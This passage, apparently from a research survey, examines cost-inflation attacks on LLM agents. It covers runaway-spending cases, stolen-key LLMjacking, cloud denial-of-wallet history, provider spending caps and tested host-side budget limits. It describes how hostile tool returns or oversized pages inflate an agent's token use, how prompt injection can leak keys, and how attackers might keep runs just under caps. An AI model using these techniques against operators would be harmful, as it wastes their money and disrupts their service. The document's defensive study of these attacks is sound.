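Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* examines a mode in which Codex pursues a goal over many turns. When Codex had to wait for something, this mode restarted the model 0.03 seconds after each turn to check again. For each check, the model reread a history of hundreds of thousands of tokens. In an archive of 3,808 sessions, the 52 that used this mode (1.4%) accounted for half of all input tokens. Yu and colleagues produced the same kind of waiting with a deliberately chosen request and tool,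 but here the host program's design alone caused it.

### A wallet that refilled itself

The fourth case comes from *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which is based on an interview with Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio. Jenkins was working on a coding project with Claude from his phone one weekend and found out at dinner that it had cost him $1,000.

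Jenkins had paid for the tokens through a prepaid wallet, which normally acts as a hard cap because the agent stops when the money runs out. He had set his to add another $1,000 from his card whenever it was empty, which removed the cap. Many of his employees have spending limits and must ask for more, but he had exempted himself.

Jenkins blamed some of the waste on the agent's mistakes and some on his own habit of encouraging it in directions he later rejected. Unlike the accounting agent, his agent wasn't caught in a runaway loop, and some of the $1,000 presumably paid for useful work. The case still shows that an operator may switch off an available limit for convenience.

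### A catalogue of 63 overruns

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected a larger set of cases from the code-sharing site GitHub. Khan searched the bug reports of 21 popular open-source projects for building or running agents, using terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. These were 63 confirmed overruns, 28 cases where a project's maintainers acknowledged a missing or broken budget feature, 14 requests for such a feature, and 5 borderline cases.

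Khan sorted all 110 reports, not only the confirmed overruns, into eight groups by mechanism.

| Mechanism | Reports |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Costs not properly visible | 22 |
| Growing context | 13 |
| Storage amplification | 13 |
| No budget feature | 12 |
| Delegation to other agents | 11 |
| Provider settings silently dropped | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

The accounting agent and the DN42 agent would fit the largest group, and the Codex case would fit the delegation group. The grouping is tentative, because a second person who sorted the same reports agreed only moderately with the first (a kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

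They agreed much better (0.84) on whether a report described a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's comment or a feature request. By those labels, 82 of the 110 reports are bugs, so the agreement doesn't validate the figure of 63 confirmed overruns. Khan acknowledges that this figure depends on how one distinguishes bugs from missing features.

Most of the losses were much smaller than those that made the news. The largest was one user's loss of about $2,150. Another user of Claude Code lost $235 in four days because the program got stuck in a loop while compressing the conversation history. In a third case, a component that observed an agent's activity sent up to 2 million tokens to a model in a single call.

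Developers often fixed these bugs within a day or two of a report. Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before it cost a user money, but a catalogue of reported overruns is unlikely to include such cases.

Khan acknowledges that the catalogue can't be used to estimate how common overruns are, because of the search terms used to build it. A second sample reduces this problem a little. Khan took 20 projects ranked by popularity, without requiring any sign of budget trouble, and found 63 possible cases in 12 of them (the main catalogue's total is also 63, by coincidence). One person assessed all of these, often from only a title and the first comment. The result suggests that overruns also occur outside the original 21 projects, but a project counts even if only one of its thousands of users had an overrun.

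Surveys don't fill the gap either. Lichtenberg cites one in which 68% of US companies reported that at least some of their AI projects had exceeded their budgets in the past year. That can happen without any runaway agents if staff use a tool more than planned.

### Bills from stolen keys

The best-documented cases of attackers running up AI bills involve a different crime, often called LLMjacking, in which someone steals an access key or other credentials and runs models on the victim's account. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that such thefts have cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars and that underground markets trade in access to models. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, adds that in some cases the charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day. The victims included banks and other financial firms, retailers,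 and technology and transport companies.

Small firms are vulnerable too. Attackers used a three-person agency's stolen keys to run Claude through Amazon, which led to a $14,000 bill in one day. Wiggers describes the case in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, the InfoQ article that also covers DN42.

These thefts have the effect of a denial-of-wallet attack, but they aren't cost-inflation attacks on agents. The thief makes the calls and gets the output, which is worth money. In a cost-inflation attack, the victim's own agent makes the calls, and the attacker only needs a way to get the agent to read their text. Cancelling a stolen key stops the thief, but cancelling the key of an agent under attack would also stop the operator's legitimate work, because the agent uses the operator's key with permission. A hard spending cap on the account limits the loss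 in both cases.

An attacker can also combine the two methods by using prompt injection to make an agent reveal a key. The charges would still come from the thief's calls, so a reported prompt injection that led to a large bill is not necessarily a case of cost inflation.

### Would anyone recognise an attack?

None of these reports documents a confirmed case in which someone planted text to raise an agent's bill, possibly because victims wouldn't recognize an attack. In the laboratory attacks described earlier, agents often completed the task correctly, so users had little reason to complain. An operator who did notice a high bill would probably find a retry loop or an unusually long tool return, which also occur without an attacker. Khan groups the overruns by how they happened, not by whether anyone caused them deliberately, so the 27 retry loops could include an attack.

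To tell the difference, an investigator would need the text the agent read before its costs rose and usage records for each call. The operator may not have kept that text, or the agent may have deleted the logs, as reportedly happened in the Codex case. Even with the text, it is hard to establish intent, because an oversized page like the museum's could be malicious or just badly built.

Wiggers reports warnings from practitioners that cloud bills lag about a day behind an agent's spending. By then a web page or a tool's replies may have changed, which makes the cause harder to find. A provider's billing errors can also look like an attack. Cross mentions an investigation into overbilling by OpenAI's agent service in September, after which the company promised refunds.

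But attacks could also be missing from the record because they are rare. Mandiant describes malicious OpenClaw skills, disguised as useful automation tools, that researchers found in February 2026. Their publishers had the same access as the attacker in Dong and colleagues' experiment, but used it to install backdoors and programs that steal information. That is more profitable, since wasting a stranger's tokens earns an attacker nothing directly. The people most likely to inflate a bill for its own sake may therefore be those with a grievance against the operator, such as a competitor, or those who, like the DN42 members, want an agent to go away.

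## Pricing terms and who bears an inflated bill

The contract that covers an agent's computation determines who loses money when the agent overspends. Cloud companies and their customers faced a similar question well before LLM agents existed.

### Billing attacks on cloud services

A server that a company owns has a fixed capacity, so too much traffic slows or crashes it. A cloud provider can rent the company more capacity as traffic rises, which keeps the service running through some overloads but adds to the bill. Christofer Hoff, a security architect at Unisys, coined the term "economic denial of sustainability" for attacks that deliberately run up this bill. Cohen wrote in *Cloud Attack* (2009) that the attacker tries to make the cloud too expensive for the victim to keep using. Route Fifty's *Could a new breed of DOS attacks make the cloud unaffordable?* (2011) added that criminals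 could extort money by threatening to drive up a company's costs.

One participant in *Pros and Cons of Cloud Computing in dealing with DDoS*, a 2009 discussion among network operators, thought customers could easily solve the problem by renegotiating their contracts so that the provider leaves attack traffic off the bill.

The provider would first have to recognise that traffic. *Exploiting Cloud Utility Models for Profit and Ruin* (Idziorek and Tannian, 2011) describes "fraudulent resource consumption", in which an attacker runs up a website's bill over a long period with requests that differ from legitimate ones only in intent. Idziorek's 2012 dissertation of the same title notes that cloud contracts made customers pay the full cost of such requests, whether or not the sender had acted in good faith. His experiments gave some hope of detection, because attackers who hadn't seen a site's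 traffic records had difficulty imitating its ordinary visitors.

*Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) applied the idea to serverless computing, where the provider runs a customer's function whenever a request arrives and charges for its running time. The paper defines denial of wallet as deliberately triggering such functions on a massive and continual scale to exhaust the victim's money. The attacker can send more requests, make each one run longer, or make it use more of other resources.

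When a provider bills by running time, an algorithmic complexity attack can also inflate the bill. Kelly and colleagues give the example of a slow regular expression in a function that the provider bills in units of 100 milliseconds and stops after five minutes. If the function normally finishes within one unit, a request that runs until the timeout costs 3,000 times as much. A shorter timeout or a limit on requests reduces the bill, but the attack can then cause an ordinary denial of service instead.

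Kelly and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded attack, but they suggest a motive. A competitor could slowly add fake traffic to a start-up's service, let the start-up borrow and invest to serve its apparent new users, and then cut off the traffic. The literature search in *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) found only 30 distinct peer-reviewed papers on the subject.

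An inflated agent run doesn't quite fit the 2021 definition, because the attacker may need only one page or tool return rather than a mass of requests. Zhang and colleagues use a broader definition that covers cheaply triggering the use of any resource someone else pays for.

### Amazon's charges for refused requests

In 2024 Amazon's cloud company, AWS, changed a billing rule. Maciej Pocwierz, a software engineer, had created a storage area, or bucket, on the company's storage service, S3. According to Pocwierz's account, excerpted in Slashdot's *How an Empty S3 Bucket Can Make Your AWS Bill Explode*, the bill had passed $1,300 two days later, and the bucket had received nearly 100 million requests to store files in a single day.

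The bill arose without an attacker, because the bucket's name happened to match a placeholder in widely used software. S3 refused unauthorised requests but still charged the bucket's owner for them. Willison (2024), in *30th April 2024*, pointed out that anyone who knew a bucket's name could therefore run up its owner's bill. At Willison's figure of $5 per million requests, the 100 million requests would account for only about $500, so the bill must have included other charges.

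AWS refunded Pocwierz as an exception, and Jeff Barr of AWS agreed publicly that customers shouldn't pay for unauthorised requests they didn't initiate. On 13 May, AWS announced in *Amazon S3 will no longer charge for several HTTP error codes* (2024) that it would stop charging for refused requests from outside the owner's account. The change covered every region by 19 August, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 no longer charges for several HTTP error codes* (2024). Owners still pay for successful requests, as AWS's *Billing for Amazon S3 error responses* explains, so a flood of valid downloads would cost them money.

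AWS could do this because it can identify from its own records the requests that S3 refused and that came from outside the account. Model providers have no such test for a cost-inflation attack on an agent, because the victim's own host program makes every call with a valid key. To waive the charge, the provider would have to decide whether the text that prompted the call was malicious.

### Four ways to pay for an agent

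Under metered pricing, the operator pays for every token, so an attack costs the operator money and brings the model provider revenue. If the operator reaches a spending cap, it loses service. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard customer tiers. At the cap, Anthropic pauses the customer's use until the next month unless it grants a higher limit.

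Suppose an operator with the $500 cap plans 2,000 of the 10-call runs described earlier, spread evenly over a month. With caching, they cost $0.22 each, or $440 in total. If an attack turns every run into the 40-call run, which costs $0.97, the operator reaches the cap after about 515 runs, on the eighth day. The operator has then spent $60 more than planned for the month, and the agent may be out of service for the remaining three weeks.

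Prepaid credit limits the loss to the balance. For Gemini models, Google's *Billing* sets a minimum purchase of $10 and a maximum of $5,000. When the balance reaches zero, every key in every project on the same billing account stops working, so an attack on one agent can also disable unrelated products. In *Prepay for the Gemini API to get more control over your spend*, Google presents prepayment as a way to avoid surprise end-of-month charges. Since August, customers who pay after use have been able to switch to prepayment, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026).

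Automatic refill removes most of this protection, as it did for the software executive whose wallet kept refilling, but Google recommends it to prevent interruptions. Its monthly tier caps still apply, so a customer on the lowest paid tier can't lose much more than $250 a month.

Under a fixed subscription with a quota, the model provider bears the cost of extra computation until the subscriber reaches the quota. After that, the subscriber either loses access until the quota resets or pays for the excess if the plan allows it. Google Cloud's *How billing works in Gemini Enterprise* describes a quota that an organisation's users share, with optional metered use above it and a monthly spending limit.

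When users share a quota, one person's runaway agent can use up their colleagues' allowance. Limits on individual users reduce this risk. OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes an individual limit that can stop a user before the shared credits run out. If the credits do run out, a separate limit determines whether work can continue at extra cost.

A subscription may not cover an agent's work. According to Anthropic's *Set a spend limit*, Claude's work in Slack channels is charged to the organisation's usage balance instead of to individual subscriptions, and the organisation can set a monthly cap on this spending.

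In the fourth arrangement, which Yu and colleagues assume, a software company sells an agent for a flat fee and pays a model provider by the token. Suppose a customer pays $20 a month and makes 50 requests that normally cost the seller $0.22 each. The seller spends $11 and keeps $9. If each request costs $0.97 instead, the seller spends $48.50 and loses $28.50. The customer, who may be the attacker, pays nothing extra. Yu and colleagues add that a seller shouldn't charge for a task the agent fails to complete, but still owes the model provider for the tokens.

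If all of a seller's customers share one model-provider account with a hard spending cap, one customer can run the bill up to the cap and cut off service to the rest. Giving large customers separate projects, each with its own limit, would confine the outage to one project.

### Which limits stop work and which only warn

Providers offer both alerts and hard caps, and the names can make it hard to tell which is which. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, for example, a monthly limit stops calls only if the customer also turns on enforcement. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* similarly distinguishes caps from budgets that only send alerts. AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock costs*, a guide for customers who run models through Amazon's Bedrock service, warns that alerts don't stop spending and that a hard limit requires attaching an action to the budget.

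The table compares the terms in the companies' 2026 documentation.

| Service | At the limit | Where it applies | How quickly usage counts | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Alerts warn; optional hard limits stop calls | Organisation or project | Short delay, so spending can slightly exceed the limit | No rule given with the limits |
| Anthropic API | Tier caps and customers' own limits stop calls | Organisation or workspace | No figure given | No rule given with the limits |
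| Google Gemini API | Caps stop calls | Billing account or project | Delay of up to about 10 minutes | Customer pays for overruns; unused prepaid credit is normally non-refundable |
| Google Cloud spend caps | Alerts at 50%, 80% and 100%; new calls stop above 100% | One service in one project | Not instant, but faster than billing reports, which can take over a day | Google bills overruns as usual |
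| AWS Budgets | Alerts warn; stopping work needs an added action | Account or tagged usage | Updates usually 8–12 hours apart | Support has refunded some charges case by case |

The delays matter most when an agent spends quickly. The accounting agent described earlier cost its company at least $830 a minute. At that rate, a 10-minute delay would cost about $8,300, and an AWS budget would probably not have updated until the run was over. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) states that users are responsible for whatever they spend during the delay.

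AWS customers can build faster spending limits themselves. AWS re:Post's *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock* describes two systems. One blocks users about an hour after they overspend and costs about $3.50 a month to run. The other blocks them almost immediately and costs about $15.50 a month. A budget action can also shut down rented servers. However, according to AWS's *Budgets best practices*, if a server is in a group that expands automatically, AWS restarts or replaces it unless a second action removes the permission needed to do so.

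In August, AWS (2026) extended its automatic detection of unusual spending to Claude and other third-party models on Bedrock, but the detection only sends alerts. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an automated log of changes to companies' terms, lists new AWS spending limits that can pause or close accounts, apparently as part of one new programme.

Some hard caps have gaps that particularly affect agents. Google warns that long agent sessions may exceed a project's cap. At Anthropic, a customer's limit on the default workspace may not count or stop hosted agent sessions or some use of Claude Code, so only the organisation-wide limit reliably covers them. On Google Cloud, if an operator lifts a cap to restore service, the cap won't trigger again that month unless the operator also raises the amount. An operator who doesn't know this could restart an agent during an attack with no cap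 in place.

Rate limits also restrict losses. On Anthropic's lowest standard tier, an organisation can use at most 500,000 uncached input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute on Claude Fable 5.2. At list prices, that comes to $8 a minute, so an attack would take about an hour to reach the $500 monthly cap. But input read from the cache doesn't count towards the rate limit, so an attack that makes agents reread long histories could run up charges faster.

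Providers can also change how spending limits work. In *Project limits not being respected*, an OpenAI customer reports that support staff confirmed that project limits, once hard, now only triggered notifications. Participants in another discussion, *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, recalled that the limits used to stop calls. OpenAI has since documented hard limits again, but an operator who relied on the old ones could have lost protection without noticing.

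A spending cap can also block a project before it reaches the limit. *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED "monthly spending cap exceeded" despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026) reports that Google blocked a project for about 15 hours although it had spent only ¥9,089. This is one user's account, and the cause is unknown.

Refunds are too uncertain for an operator to plan on. AWS's refund to Pocwierz and its reduction of the DN42 operator's bill were both discretionary. Google doesn't charge for the tokens in a request that fails with an error, but this rarely helps the victim of an inflated run, because an agent can fail at its task even when every model call succeeds.

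### Who should control the cost

Zhang and colleagues argue that the host program should control how much an agent's history costs. Tool servers supply text and model providers measure it, but only the host program also has the task and the authorised budget and controls whether the agent makes another call. Approving a tool in advance isn't enough, because approval determines which service the agent may contact but not how often the operator will pay to process its replies. The maintainers of the MCP toolkit for Python took the same position when they closed the group's report.

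Few tool servers limit costs themselves. Zhang and colleagues audited the full code of 95 randomly chosen public repositories for MCP servers and connection software. They found a working safeguard, such as a limit on reply size or the number of calls, in 17, and only one limited cost. This isn't necessarily a failing if the host program is responsible for setting limits, but operators can't count on the tool software to protect them. The audit doesn't show how many host programs have limits, and it would have missed limits that operators set in their own configuration.

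Limits enforced by the model provider are useful because they still work when the host program fails. A provider meters every call on an account, including subagent calls that a faulty host program fails to count and calls made with a stolen key. It can also build a cap once for all its customers, many of whom lack the skill or time to build their own.

A customer's bill may keep growing after they have disabled everything they can. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer who reported that charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes after they had deleted all their keys. Some of those charges may have been for earlier use that appeared late, but Google could tell whether the spending had stopped and the developer couldn't.

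A provider's monthly cap, however, applies only to total spending, so it doesn't catch a single question about opening hours that costs $5. When the cap takes effect, it may stop every agent on the account. The host program can limit spending on each task and leave the provider's cap to limit the total.

Who should pay is harder to decide when spending passes a hard cap because the provider counted it late. Google charges the customer, who has no way to shorten the delay. There is a good argument that the provider should absorb the excess, since it would then have a reason to count faster. But customers could then send a burst of expensive requests just before reaching the cap to get the excess free. Rate limits would reduce that abuse, and the provider could also absorb at most a fixed amount per month.

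Incentives are best aligned when the company that writes the host program also pays for the tokens, as a software seller that charges a flat fee may do. They are less well aligned when an operator pays by the token to use Claude Code or Codex, because Anthropic and OpenAI write those host programs and also sell the computation. If the host program is expected to control costs, much of the responsibility then falls on the model provider. The operator still chooses the tools and the budget, but the provider determines how the program resends history, how it counts subagents and when it stops.

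## Tests of budgets, caps and monitors

The host program controls whether to make another model call, so it can stop an expensive run before the provider bills for more. In their study of hostile tool returns, Zhang and colleagues tested four limits that a host program can enforce before each call.

### Four limits on the next call

The limits cover input size, input growth since the previous call, the number of tool calls, and the money spent so far. The table lists the three settings tested.

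| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per call | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Input tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Growth in tokens between calls | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Growth as a multiple of the first input | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Turns in a row with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls per session | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Spending per session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

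The growth limit triggers when an input exceeds either growth figure, but the multiple applies only if the input has grown by more than 2,000 tokens.

The museum run would stay within every moderate limit. The strict setting would stop it before its third call, which has 8,400 input tokens. If the first museum's page were 25,000 tokens long, the input would grow by 25,200 tokens and the moderate setting would stop the run before the second call. The relaxed setting would let the run finish at three times its normal cost.

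The host program has to check the limits after a tool replies but before it sends the reply to the model. If it waits until after the model call, the provider has already billed the text as input. The check takes about four microseconds, so it adds almost no delay.

The host program can count tool calls and estimate input tokens in advance, but it can't predict the length of the model's response. In *Agent Contracts*, a proposal for giving agents formal budgets, Ye and Tan (2026) point out that a call's total token use is known only when the call ends. The last call can therefore overshoot a spending cap, as in the earlier $8 example. In one of their tests, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the host program stopped it.

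A host program can limit the excess by lowering the response cap as the money runs out. Suppose a run on GPT-6.2 Sol has spent 8 cents of a 10-cent budget, and the next input is 5,000 tokens. The input costs 1 cent, which leaves 1 cent for output, enough for 1,000 tokens. With a response cap of 1,000 tokens, the call can't exceed the budget. But hidden reasoning may use up all 1,000 tokens before any answer appears.

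### Recorded and live attacks

Zhang and colleagues used the token counts from 41 recorded multi-turn attacks to calculate when the limits would have triggered. Each of the three settings would have ended all 41 attacks early.

This result is weak evidence about attackers who adapt, because the recorded attacks ran without these limits and none was designed to react to one. An attacker who noticed that runs were ending early could try shorter replies or spread the cost over more runs. The settings were also low for some kinds of work. In the records of everyday use described earlier, the median input in Claude Code was 123,000 tokens, so even the relaxed setting would block a typical call.

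The researchers partly addressed the problem by constructing seven sequences of token counts, six of which kept growth below the moderate limit. Another limit stopped each of those six, and the most expensive sequence cost $0.105. This shows that one limit can stop a sequence that another misses, but these sequences were also fixed in advance. A patient attacker could aim to keep each run just under $0.10, about seven times the $0.014 average for harmless runs with known prices.

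The growth limit usually triggered first. Without it, five of the six attack types lasted until the fourth to sixth turn instead of the second or third, and 4 to 15 times as much of their cost got through. A much simpler rule, a 20,000-token input ceiling, also stopped all six types, but it let through about 26% of an attack on average, compared with 5% for a version of the growth limit.

In a live test with 25 attack sessions, the limits stopped 23 before the next model call. In the other two, the provider, Groq, rejected the request as too large before the limits could act, so those sessions didn't test the limits. In a separate live test on Mistral, the limits blocked all 10 attacks and let all 20 harmless tasks finish. The harmless tasks had only four steps, so it is still unknown from this test whether the limits would interrupt longer work.

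### How often the limits interrupt legitimate work

The moderate growth limit caused two false alarms in 1,050 harmless runs (0.19%). These runs were five passes through the same 210 scenarios, so they cover much less variety than 1,050 separate tasks would. Both false alarms occurred in runs with very short first inputs, where a modest increase is a large percentage.

The rate would be higher for an agent that reads long documents. A single 25,000-token documentation page would trigger the limit, even if nobody meant harm. So would the longest tool returns, all over 12,000 tokens, in the 600 coding runs that Kumar and Pandey examined.

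The moderate cap on consecutive tool turns did far more damage. It allowed only five such turns and, as mentioned earlier, interrupted all 60 of the longer harmless workflows. Zhang and colleagues then changed the rule so that it applied only when the history was also growing. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 workflows, and the four limits together still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. But the researchers had used those 60 workflows to design the rule, so it needs a test on new ones. It may also be weaker against loops with short replies, such as the repeated status checks in Yu and colleagues' experiments, which would continue until they reached a different limit.

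The $0.10 spending cap still stopped 7 of the 60 workflows. The researchers therefore compared it with a schedule that raised the cap as the agent made progress. They ran 24 tasks under each policy on one Mistral model, with the other three limits turned off. Each task had 10 milestones, and the schedule raised the cap from $0.10 to $0.13 after seven milestones and to $0.16 after all ten. The host program verified the milestones, so neither the model nor a tool could raise the cap by claiming progress.

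| Policy | Tasks completed | Runs stopped by the cap | Average cost per run | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap of $0.10 | 13 of 24 | 9 | $0.099 | $0.183 |
| Up to $0.16, released with progress | 22 of 24 | 0 | $0.113 | $0.123 |

The comparison doesn't show that tying money to progress helped, because the second policy also allowed more spending. All nine interrupted runs had passed nine of their ten milestones. A flat cap of $0.13 might have let those runs finish too, but the researchers didn't test one.

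Caching may also have affected the result. Eight of the nine interruptions happened when the fixed policy ran first on a task. When it ran second, it read 43% of its input from the cache, compared with 15% when it ran first, so its budget lasted longer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't draw a clear conclusion about progress because of the budgets, the run order and the caching.

The test shows the danger of setting a cap slightly too low. The median run under the more generous policy cost $0.114, which is above the fixed cap. The fixed cap reduced the average cost of a run by 12% but raised the cost per completed task by about 50%, because the operator paid for nine runs that stopped just before the end.

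### History compression as a defence

Compressing the history can remove an attacker's padding without ending the run. In the comparison described earlier, replacing old tool returns with short lists of facts preserved most of the agents' success on tasks that needed earlier information, while deleting the returns did not. Keeping the full history worked about as well as the lists, with at least 10 successes out of 12 for each provider, but cost 29% to 33% more.

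The host program made the lists with fixed rules and no extra model call. This saves money, and no model has to read the hostile text to summarise it. But the rules have to be written for the kind of fact the task needs, and an attacker might disguise padding as facts of that kind. The tests didn't include this attack, so a sensible operator would also limit the length of the lists.

Because compression doesn't limit the number of calls, Zhang and colleagues propose using it together with the four limits.

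### Budgets for agents that start other agents

Ye and Tan begin with a report of two agents that asked each other for clarification for 11 days and ran up a $47,000 bill. They propose that every agent run under a contract, a record that states what the agent may use and when it must stop. The contract can set separate limits on tokens, tool calls, time and money, and the run ends when the agent reaches any of them.

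An agent that starts subagents must pay for them from its own budget. For example, an agent that has $8, keeps 10% in reserve and divides the rest equally among four subagents gives each $1.80. Any money left over returns to a shared pool. With 800 subagents, each would get less than a cent. A rule like this would have limited total spending in the reported Codex case, where one request led to 826 child tasks.

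The rule worked in a test with three agents that researched 50 topics in sequence, and the agents' budgets never added up to more than the total. However, this measures tokens allocated rather than tokens used, so the agent that used 56,000 tokens instead of 40,000 didn't count as a violation. The group can still exceed the total budget if several subagents go over their own budgets on their last calls, though the reserve makes this less likely.

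In another experiment, Ye and Tan ran 70 programming problems with and without a contract. One agent wrote code, and a second tested it and asked for corrections. The contract set a budget of 50,000 tokens and allowed three rounds of correction, and the host program regularly updated the agents on how many tokens and rounds they had used. Without a contract, the agents could take up to six rounds and had no token limit.

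Average use fell by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The published average and variance imply that no run under a contract used more than about 30,000 tokens, so none reached the 50,000-token budget. The savings must have come from the limit on rounds, the messages about the budget, or both. The messages probably mattered, since average tokens per model call fell to a fifth while the number of calls only halved.

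The agents solved 37 of the 70 problems with a contract and 42 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real loss. Either way, the agents used almost 90% fewer tokens per solved problem with the contract.

These runs were all harmless, so the experiment can't show how well the messages would work under attack. A model may exceed a stated budget that is tight, and hostile text could lead it to continue. Ye and Tan therefore also have the host program enforce the limits.

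### Limits in published tool servers

Only 17 of the 95 MCP repositories in the audit described earlier had a safeguard (17.9%, 95% confidence interval 11.5% to 26.8%), so an operator cannot assume that tool servers limit their own replies. Nine of the 17 limited repeated calls or steps, seven limited the rate of requests, five limited the amount of text, and one limited cost. Some had more than one kind of safeguard.

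Zhang and colleagues first searched 3,830 repositories for words that suggest safeguards, usually checking one file in each. They found safeguards in only 1.9% of the repositories. When they searched all the code in the smaller sample of repositories, they found that the first method had missed 16 of the 17 with safeguards. The 17.9% figure from the full search is therefore much more reliable.

The figure may still be too low. The full audit also relied on recognisable words, so it could miss a limit that a programmer had expressed unusually. It could not detect limits that an operator had set in a deployed system's configuration, in a gateway between the agent and its tools, or at the model provider. The sample also gave an abandoned project the same weight as a server that thousands of people use.

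Host programs appear to be better equipped. Ye and Tan compared eight popular agent frameworks and found that all offered timeouts and iteration limits. But operators don't always use them, as several of the reported overruns show.

### OWASP's guidance

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, lists the ten main risks to LLM applications. OWASP (2026) released the current edition on 3 August. "Unbounded consumption" rose from tenth place to sixth, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti. The entry now emphasises that an attacker can cause expensive computation at almost no cost.

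The ranking mostly reflects expert opinion. A community vote counts for three quarters of it, and a collection of 7,714 incidents, of which OWASP could classify 6,639, counts for the rest. Sixth place therefore doesn't mean that these attacks are the sixth most common.

The previous entry, OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, recommended limits on input size, requests and processing time, among other measures. Invicti reports that the new entry also calls for token-counting controls, spending caps and automatic cut-offs for individual agents, because counting requests is no longer enough. The experiments are consistent with this. In Yu and colleagues' test, one user request led to 200 tool calls, which a limit on user requests would not have caught.

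OWASP's *Input threats* recommends hard caps on each agent's or session's tool calls, running time and memory, with tighter caps for agents that read untrusted text. It says the agent must not enforce these caps itself. It also advises operators to monitor the total use of all their agents, which could reveal an attacker who keeps each run below its cap. This is advice rather than a tested system, and it says an attacker can still do harm within the budget.

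Monitors that check only an agent's answer often miss inflated cost, because the answer may be correct. OWASP recommends recording each tool call's place in the sequence and the session's cumulative resource use, which would reveal a loop even if it ended in a correct answer. It also warns that overly aggressive automatic responses can disrupt legitimate use, as the fixed cap on tool turns did.

### Which classical repairs carry over

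Most of the repairs for classical complexity attacks have some counterpart for agents.

| Classical repair | Counterpart for agents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on input | Limits on tool returns and model inputs | Long legitimate documents also trigger them |
| Timeouts | Limits on calls, time or spending | The last call can overshoot, and many runs can each reach the limit |
| Algorithms with a better worst case | History compression | The summary may omit something, and calls remain unlimited |
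| Secret keys for hash tables | No clear counterpart | A long page is expensive whatever secret the operator chooses |
| Serving costly work last | Scheduling on an operator's own servers | A metered bill still rises if the work eventually runs |

The spending cap can't interrupt a model call once it has started, just as the timeouts in Wikimedia's outage couldn't interrupt a running regular expression. Ye and Tan argue that a complete solution needs changes by model providers, such as a way to reserve part of a budget before a call, or to stop a response midway and keep what the model has written.

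Secret keys are the most important defense that agents lack. In universal hashing, a secret key makes it hard to find inputs that consume excessive resources, and it hardly affects other users. The limits on agents leave such inputs just as easy to find and only restrict how much each one can consume.

### Exhausting a cap to stop the service

An attacker can also exploit a cap by making a run exhaust its budget, since the run may then end without an answer. Zhang and colleagues accept this and call the result a loss of availability.

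An attacker who controls a tool's replies can usually interrupt tasks that need the tool by returning errors, so the cap gives this attacker little new power over those tasks. The more serious problem is that the cap lets the attacker interrupt work that doesn't depend on the tool. One museum's oversized page could use up the budget for a question about three museums, and a few inflated runs could exhaust a budget that all of an operator's agents share.

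Removing the cap wouldn't solve this, since an attack could still exhaust the operator's prepaid credit or reach the provider's monthly limit. Giving each run its own smaller cap works better. Suppose an operator has a daily budget of $300 for 1,000 runs that normally cost $0.22 each, and 10 of those runs process hostile text. The other 990 cost $217.80, which leaves $8.22 for each of the 10. If they cost more than that on average, the budget runs out and some other users get no service. With an additional cap of $1 per run, the 10 runs cost about $10, and at most 10 users lose their answers.

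Caps on each run don't help much if the hostile text comes from a tool that every run uses. Every run may reach its cap, and a higher cap would only make each failure more expensive. The operator has to disconnect the tool, which OWASP lists among the possible responses to an incident. A host program could do this automatically when many runs reach their caps after calling the same tool, but it might also disconnect a popular tool that is merely slow or verbose.

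The host program can also reject one oversized return and let the run continue. The museum agent could answer from the other two pages and tell the user it couldn't read the third. This is a form of what OWASP calls graceful degradation, where a system under strain keeps partly working instead of failing completely.

For some services, an interruption is worse than a large bill. OWASP allows exceptions to rate limits that would block a safety-critical function, such as emergency dispatch or medical triage. The same reasoning applies to spending caps. An operator might set an alert at the normal cost and a hard cap far above it, and accept the extra expense while someone investigates.
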